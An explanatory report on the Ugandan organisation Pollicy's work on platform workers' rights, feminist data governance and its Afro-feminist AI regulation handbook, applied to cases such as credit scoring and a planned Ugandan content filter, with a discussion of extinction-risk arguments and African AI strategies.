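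Fairwork's *Uganda Ratings 2023*, apparently the latest for the country, covers 12 ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms. Glovo scored two points, one for clear contracts and one for letting workers appeal against disciplinary decisions. The other 11, including Uber, Bolt, Jumia and SafeBoda, scored zero.

A zero means the researchers lacked evidence that a platform met the standards, so an uncooperative company may score lower than it deserves. The workers' accounts still point to serious problems, with women describing harassment, robbery and strangling. Some avoided night work and lost income from the busiest delivery hours. Others shared their live location in WhatsApp groups so colleagues would notice if they stopped moving.

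The lack of specific rules for platform work in Uganda explains the scores better than foreign exploitation does, because it affects workers whoever owns the company. Glovo, the only platform to score any points, is Spanish, while SafeBoda, which scored none, started in Uganda.

Pollicy's *Fair Digital Kazi* (2025) turns such complaints into demands ("kazi" is Swahili for work). The manifesto grew out of a session that Pollicy held at a data governance conference in Nairobi in February 2025, with workers, activists and labour organisers. Pollicy makes seven demands:

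- recognition of platform workers as essential members of the labour force
- research on digital work in Africa, led by African institutions
- protection for platform workers in national labour law
- transparent algorithms, with human review of decisions such as account suspensions
- the right to organise and bargain collectively
- safe ways to report harassment
- workers' control over their personal and performance data

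Pollicy also supports a binding convention from the International Labour Organization. Nabiswa (2026) reported in *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* that Kenyan workers' groups hoped the June 2026 labour conference in Geneva would produce one. National governments would still have to enforce it, and the Ugandan ratings suggest how far platforms would have to change.

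### What Pollicy wants instead

Data protection laws mainly give individuals rights over their own records, such as the right to see, correct or delete them. Pollicy wants these rights, but a driver who deletes his records does not change a pay algorithm trained on data from thousands of other drivers. Bobina adds that laws in the four countries studied leave out anonymised and aggregated data, which can also cause harm.

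Pollicy therefore also wants groups to have power over data. The manifesto would require platforms to negotiate in good faith with workers' organisations and publish the results. Bobina proposes that data holders negotiate with the people their data describes, and suggests "community justice" as a cheaper way to settle disputes than going to court. It may be easier for women to reach, but local men could dominate it.

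Another option is data stewardship, in which a trusted body manages data in the interest of the people or community it comes from. The closest proposal in Iyer and colleagues' study of feminist movements is a "data collaborative", in which feminist groups would pool their data, agree on common measures and ethical rules, and govern the collection themselves. This would help small groups that can't afford research. But the same study found that competition for donors leads organisations to keep data from each other, and that many can't protect the sensitive records they already hold. A shared collection would need secure storage and clear rules on access.

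Pollicy also wants to change how governments tax technology companies. Iyer and colleagues favour treating a multinational as a single business and dividing its taxable profit among countries according to where it really operates. A loss reported by a Dutch subsidiary would then no longer shield profits made in Africa from tax.

Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* summarises a June 2025 forum where the Kenyan ambassador Bitange Ndemo argued that governments should show citizens the benefits of data before introducing complex regulation. Meta's Kojo Boakye warned against over-regulation but supported using the AU Data Policy Framework to make national laws more alike.

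That framework is the African Union's guidance to member states on governing data. The union's executive council endorsed it in February 2022, but it is not legally binding, according to CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework*. Governments must therefore write its principles into their own laws and policies, so Meta and Pollicy can both support the framework while wanting very different laws.

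Pollicy's *Infosheet* (2025) describes an 18-month project, from August 2024 to February 2026, to bring gender equality into this process, funded by the European Union and five of its members. Pollicy planned a training course, a model handbook for policymakers, a network of African women who work on data policy, and a data governance scorecard that it would test in three countries. It also listed the Africa Data Governance Hub, an open online platform, as an outside partner. *Niyel Launches Africa Data Governance Hub* (Okeowo, 2022) reported that the advocacy firm Niyel and its partners started the platform in 2022.

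It is unclear how much of this Pollicy had completed when the project was due to end, or whether any government changed a law because of it. GIZ, the German development agency that coordinates Pollicy's project, says in *The Strategic Leap of Unifying Data Governance Frameworks in Africa* that Mozambique has drafted its first national data governance policy in line with the AU framework. The draft suggests that the framework can influence national policy, but it is not evidence that Pollicy's work did so.

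## How does Pollicy want AI in Africa to be governed?

Pollicy wants governments to judge an AI system by what it could do to people, and to keep it out of use if nobody can estimate the harm. The fullest account of this approach is *Towards Afro-feminist AI*, a short 2023 handbook by Amber Sinha and Bobina Zulfa. Sinha works on law and technology and used to run the Centre for Internet and Society in India. Zulfa, a researcher at Pollicy, also wrote the later study of gender data in four African countries.

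### From buying AI to regulating it

Iyer had raised the problem a few years earlier in an essay for the Goethe-Institut, *What does the future of feminist AI look like?*, apparently from about 2020. She wrote that African governments were buying AI from foreign vendors under "murky procurement contracting", and that the public learned little about how the algorithms worked or what governments would do with them later. Her examples included facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe. She wanted feminist groups to help write the rules before harm occurred.

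By 2022 Pollicy was drafting a framework for AI governance. It showed an early version at DataFest that July, according to Digital Watch's *Afro-feminist AI governance; challenges and lessons* (2022). In November it discussed the framework in Addis Ababa at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. According to the forum's transcript, *Afro-feminist AI Governance* (2022), Zulfa told the session that global AI principles had left out African women and that developers design for a "universal user" who does not exist. Kristophina Shilongo, a Namibian researcher on the panel, gave the example of a chatbot for abused women that may assume each woman has her own phone, when many women in southern Africa share one with their abuser.

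In the handbook, Sinha and Zulfa set out four principles:

- Communities should have rights over data alongside individuals.
- Regulation should confront exploitation and spread power over data more fairly.
- The law should recognise and protect the hidden workers who label data for AI.
- People and communities should keep control over decisions about their own lives, and that includes control over their data.

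The first principle draws on Ubuntu, an African idea of community, and can conflict with the last. For example, a village might agree to share its health records while one woman refuses. Sinha said at the forum that individual choice should take priority in such cases, but the handbook has no such rule. Women may need one, as a Namibian conservation scheme described by Shilongo suggests. The scheme managed shared resources in the name of Ubuntu, until its organisers realised that only men were benefiting.

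### Questions for a regulator

Sinha and Zulfa want policymakers to put a series of questions to any proposed system:

- Do people have to use it, and can they control it?
- Is there a wide gap between those who use it and those it affects?
- Does it model or predict human behaviour?
- Is it likely to affect women or groups at risk?
- How likely and how severe is the harm, and can anyone estimate this with existing knowledge?
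- Can a human supervise it, and check its conclusions afterwards?
- Does a private company design it, run it, or both?
- Does it use personal data, even in anonymised form?

The answers help determine how strict the rules should be. An industry code may be enough for an AI tool that forecasts the weather for farmers, because they can usually ignore it and it needs no data about anyone's behaviour. Predictive policing would need stricter rules, because police officers must use whatever software the state adopts and the software tries to guess who will commit a crime. Before using it, the authorities would have to show that it is proportionate and that no reasonable alternative exists.

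Legislation is the most rigid and enforceable form of regulation, but it covers only harms that someone can identify and prove. Self-regulation can cover more kinds of harm, but companies face no clear penalty for breaking their own codes. Sinha and Zulfa doubt that the ethical principles of companies such as Google and Microsoft can protect human rights. Under co-regulation, the government sets the goals and supervises while industry writes the detailed standards, ideally with civil society taking part.

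In this comparison, Sinha and Zulfa are wrong to say that all ethical AI is legal, because laws can be unjust. For example, a chatbot that gave gay Ugandans supportive advice could violate Uganda's 2023 Anti-Homosexuality Act.

### The risk table

The handbook then sorts systems by the likelihood and severity of harm:

| Likelihood of harm | Severity of harm | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
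| High | High | State use of predictive policing, credit rating or school dropout prediction, with incomplete data and no thorough impact assessment | Ban until the problems are fixed |
| Low | High | Flood or crop-price forecasts that use good data but could ruin people if wrong | State-run human rights impact assessment, with external checks on compliance |
| High | Low | Unproven pilots, or traffic management | Strong redress, so that even one injured person can get compensation |
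| Low | Low | Well-tested systems that do not directly affect civil liberties or economic rights | Light regulation, with strong industry codes |

Another rule overrides the table. If nobody can reasonably estimate the likelihood or severity of harm, the system must not be deployed until scientists can.

The table gives officials a starting point, but it has no thresholds for "high" and "low", so two regulators could put the same system in different rows. The state would also assess its own systems in some cases. A ministry can check a private forecasting company from outside, but it is a poor judge of software that the police have bought, because both are part of the state.

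Many African states would struggle to regulate AI. Bridget Boakye of the Tony Blair Institute told the Internet Governance Forum session that about 33 African countries had data protection laws at the start of 2022, but only 18 had an authority to enforce them. Sinha suggested that regulators with few staff learn from enforcement elsewhere, such as the American practice of punishing large companies to deter others.

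### Checking a system and its effects

The handbook proposes a test called retrospective adequation for opaque systems, whose reasoning people cannot follow. Such a system must come with enough information about its model and data for a human supervisor to assess its conclusion independently afterwards, using ordinary methods. Sinha and Zulfa do not require a full explanation of how the system works.

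If a program predicted that a pupil would drop out, the supervisor would receive the records of attendance, marks and unpaid fees that the prediction was based on and reach her own view. The program fails the test if those records don't give her enough information to do so.

This is more practical than requiring every model to be fully explainable. It works best where people did the job before the software did, and less well where a model combines thousands of variables that nobody could weigh by hand, or where a supervisor has 200 cases a day and approves them all.

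Under the equality duty, public bodies must by law have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and must advance equality of opportunity. The wording is familiar from British law. A police force would have to consider whether its software treats women or minorities worse, without waiting for a complaint. But an authority could consider a risk carefully and still go ahead. Sinha and Zulfa also recommend the duty for financial services, although the duty as they define it would not bind private lenders.

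Gender impact assessments could fill some of that gap. The assessor defines the problem, studies the context, compares the options and makes recommendations. Sinha and Zulfa add that the assessor should examine how gender combines with other disadvantages, such as poverty or disability, and repeat the assessment throughout design and use. They also want procurement teams to include people from the community a system will serve, which addresses Iyer's complaint about government contracts.

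### Credit scoring as a test case

Sinha and Zulfa point out that a borrower will have little choice about accepting a credit score based on her phone records once most lenders use such scores, even though no law forces her to. The lender uses the score, but the borrower suffers if it is wrong. Because the system also predicts her behaviour, Sinha and Zulfa want lenders to explain why it is more accurate than older methods and to be fully open about the data.

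A gender assessment might find that women who use SIM cards registered to their husbands have no phone history of their own. To meet the test of retrospective adequation, the lender could give a loan officer the applicant's income, debts and repayment record to make a separate decision. Improving the model's overall accuracy would not be enough, because it could still turn away more reliable women than reliable men.

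The handbook is inconsistent about how to regulate credit rating. The table puts it in the row for a ban, but in the text Sinha and Zulfa again rate both likelihood and severity as high and suggest only limits on the data lenders may use, compulsory pilots, and data standards certified by a co-regulatory committee.

The ban and the supervised pilot can partly be reconciled, because the table's example is a state system with incomplete data and no proper assessment. A sensible reading is that the ban applies first and a supervised pilot is the way to get it lifted. But a pilot that decides real loans can still do harm. A lender could avoid this by first running the model on old applications, or by scoring new ones while loan officers still make the decisions.

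### Uganda's content filter

In September 2026 Uganda's ICT minister, Kasule Lumumba, said the Uganda Communications Commission was buying an AI system to filter words and content before they spread on digital platforms. She spoke of sexually explicit posts, children's safety and the erosion of culture. The government had not disclosed which system it would buy, the cost, the categories of content it would target or the start date, according to allAfrica's *Govt Eyes Ai Tool to Tackle Rising Nude, Explicit Content* (2026).

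The handbook's questions suit this case well, though the following application of them is not Pollicy's. Users presumably could not opt out of the filter. The regulator would operate it, but its mistakes would harm the people whose posts were removed. The filter would also process personal data, since posts often identify who wrote them.

A filter might protect women by stopping the spread of deepfakes or stolen intimate photographs, but it might also block advice on sexual health or a woman's own account of abuse. Lumumba acknowledged that the system would have to understand local languages, which is difficult. The Stimson Center's *Needs and Wants* describes research at Makerere University which found that Luganda-English translation systems often rendered women, or people whose gender was unstated, as men. Filtering is a different task, but the result is a reason to test any Luganda system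 for gender bias before relying on it.

How serious a mistake is depends partly on who controls the list of banned words, because they could later use a filter bought to remove nudity to remove criticism. In 2024 the same commission gave outlets running Facebook, TikTok and YouTube accounts five days to obtain authorisation or stop. In 2024 and 2025 the authorities arrested several people for insulting the president and other officials online. *Uganda takes two steps forward, five steps back on digital rights* (Kisakye, 2026) reports both the deadline and the arrests, citing a study by three digital-rights groups.

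Because the categories are undisclosed, nobody outside the government can estimate how likely that is. The no-deployment rule would therefore keep the filter out of use for now. Strong redress would not be an adequate substitute, because the same study found that Uganda's data protection office has too little power to fine offenders or award compensation. Retrospective adequation would require the commission to keep each blocked post and the reason for blocking it. A narrower tool that matched new uploads against images victims had reported would be much easier to justify.

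### Is extinction risk a distraction?

Sinha and Zulfa open the handbook by calling warnings that AI could destroy humanity "fear-mongering". They mention a press report of a survey of more than 700 researchers, half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

They argue that the fear and the hype both attribute sentient, superhuman abilities to what are "essentially statistical models", and that the fear draws attention away from AI's more ordinary present dangers and benefits. Algorithms already influence what people read and which opportunities they pursue.

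The argument about attention has some merit when applied to an African ministry with only a few technology staff. But Sinha and Zulfa offer no evidence that warnings about extinction have reduced work on bias or labour conditions. Independent testing before release would also help with both kinds of danger.

Their argument about ability is now out of date. By late 2026 AI systems outperform human experts at some tasks in mathematics and programming, and they can carry out long pieces of work with little supervision. Superhuman ability in particular fields is no longer hype. This doesn't show that the systems are sentient. It is still fair to call them statistical models, but that description of how they work doesn't limit what they can do.

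The handbook's account of how AI is used is also out of date. Most of its examples are systems that produce a score or forecast for a person to act on. A system that takes hundreds of actions by itself may do damage before a supervisor reviews its work.

The best reply to Sinha and Zulfa uses their own reasoning. They write that a severe enough harm may justify more scrutiny even if it is unlikely. No harm is more severe than extinction, so a regulator could ignore it only if the chance were negligible, and half the researchers in the survey they mention thought it was not.

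Their concern with power supports the same conclusion, because a few foreign companies are taking a risk on behalf of everyone and Africans have almost no say in it. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, calls the questions about superintelligence "hypothetical yet serious" and argues that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms but has little influence. At the Internet Governance Forum session, an audience member from Johannesburg had praised the panel but seen a risk that it would "self-marginalize" by leaving the big questions to others.

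Taken literally, the no-deployment rule would cover the most capable models, because the likelihood of a catastrophe can't be reasonably estimated. Experts disagree widely about it, and no accepted method can settle the question. But Sinha and Zulfa wrote the rule for an AI "solution", which usually means one particular use. A company could fairly argue that a crop-advice service has predictable risks even if it runs on a very powerful model. That argument is much weaker for a general-purpose agent with internet access, because nobody can list everything it might do.

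The rule also has a gap because it restricts only deployment. An African government that adopted it could keep a model out of its own services but could not stop a company abroad from building one. Sinha and Zulfa do not discuss any of this. When they discuss risk, they mention large language models only for their energy use.

### Pollicy's position since 2023

Pollicy has continued to focus on present harms. In *Irene Mwendwa on Women, Data, and Democracy*, an interview that probably dates from 2024, Kerley asked Mwendwa how unrepresentative AI could affect democracy. Mwendwa said that AI-generated campaign posters sometimes show women only as voters in a crowd, never as candidates or election officials, and that this could make young people less likely to consider voting for a woman. This is plausible, but she didn't say how many posters do this or give evidence that they affect votes.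 Her main proposal was that technology companies hire more Africans.

In 2025 she told Kaplan, in *Data literacy is about building informed, active citizens*, that communities should help create and vet the data used to train AI, rather than have companies take it without consent. She also said that AI that can interpret Kiswahili slang would "always" outperform generic global models. That is too strong as a general rule, because global models can learn Kiswahili too, though it may hold for a tool that detects abuse in Nairobi slang. She did not discuss extinction risk in either interview.

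Pollicy also trains people who report on AI. In 2024 it ran a week-long online workshop with the Pan Africa Center for AI Ethics for more than 50 journalists, editors, researchers and media strategists. They practised writing prompts, using AI in reporting, and adversarial testing, which means trying to make a system fail. Pollicy described what it taught but did not report whether the workshop changed anyone's journalism.

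Pollicy's policy submissions that year included comments on Kenya's draft cybersecurity strategy and an open letter on AI to African heads of state. In August 2025 it was a partner in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2025), which praised that year's AI summit in Kigali but said that some critical voices were still missing from decision-making. Pollicy's AI research in 2026 has mostly been about deepfakes and the abuse of women in politics.

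### Has Pollicy influenced AI policy?

The African Union's executive council adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. In its summary, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the union promises an ethical and equitable "Africa-centric, development-focused approach". The strategy favours explainable and auditable systems and combines support for innovation with strong regulation, according to Africa Briefing. Pollicy would agree with much of this, but Sinha and Zulfa start from whom AI could hurt and when to forbid it, rather than from what it could do for African development, as the union does.

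Turobov (2025) examined 99 African Union documents and statements from 2017 to 2024 and found that they treat AI as a driving force for a political vision before the material conditions needed to sustain it are in place. For example, nearly 600 million people in Africa have no electricity. Pollicy's plan raises a similar doubt, because it needs regulators with enough staff and expertise to carry it out.

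The open letter is the clearest attempt to influence the strategy. Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) convened the coalition behind it. MISA's *Open letter to the AU of heads of state and government* (2024) is dated 22 July, but the African Union had announced on 17 June that ministers had endorsed the strategy, so the letter came too late to shape the draft they approved. Shilongo and her co-authors explained that the coalition asked for full participation in the coming AU assembly, a government commitment to carry out the AU Data Policy Framework, and better partnerships with civil society. These demands concerned access and implementation more than the rules for AI.

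The handbook came out before the strategy and could have influenced it, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Their shared language about inclusion and transparency is weak evidence of influence, because the same ideas appear in many international guidelines.

As of October 2026, Uganda was preparing a national strategy for emerging technologies. The cabinet had asked for an AI policy, but officials widened it to include technologies such as blockchain and quantum computing, with AI as the "flagship". They plan to follow international recommendations, including UNESCO's (Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, *Ministry Engages Stakeholders on Uganda’s National Emerging Technologies Strategy*). In October 2026 the government launched a five-year data strategy, which officials described as groundwork for the national AI plan (Whitehead (2026), *Uganda Launches Five-Year Data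 Strategy as Groundwork for National AI Plan*).

Nalubwama (2026) reported in *Govt to launch National AI Strategy this year* that the government expected to launch the AI strategy by the end of the year. Meanwhile, officials were encouraging each sector to write its own rules, as the central bank had done for finance. An official at the national identity authority said people should be able to have an AI system's decision corrected, which is close to Pollicy's view.

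Pollicy would worry more about another government plan, which is to use national IDs to track what people look up on its online services. Someone who often searches for farming information, for example, would get services to match. Under the handbook's table, this modelling of citizens' behaviour by the state would be banned if the data were incomplete and nobody had thoroughly assessed the impact.

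Other Ugandan groups have tried to shape the strategy directly. Unwanted Witness' *On the Development of Uganda’s National Emerging Technologies Strategy* (2026) is a formal submission to the ministry, and CIPESA sent recommendations to the national taskforce. Pollicy does not appear to have published its own submission, and nothing yet links the strategy to Pollicy's handbook. Pollicy may have contributed privately or through partners, since the ministry also gathered views in interviews and focus groups.
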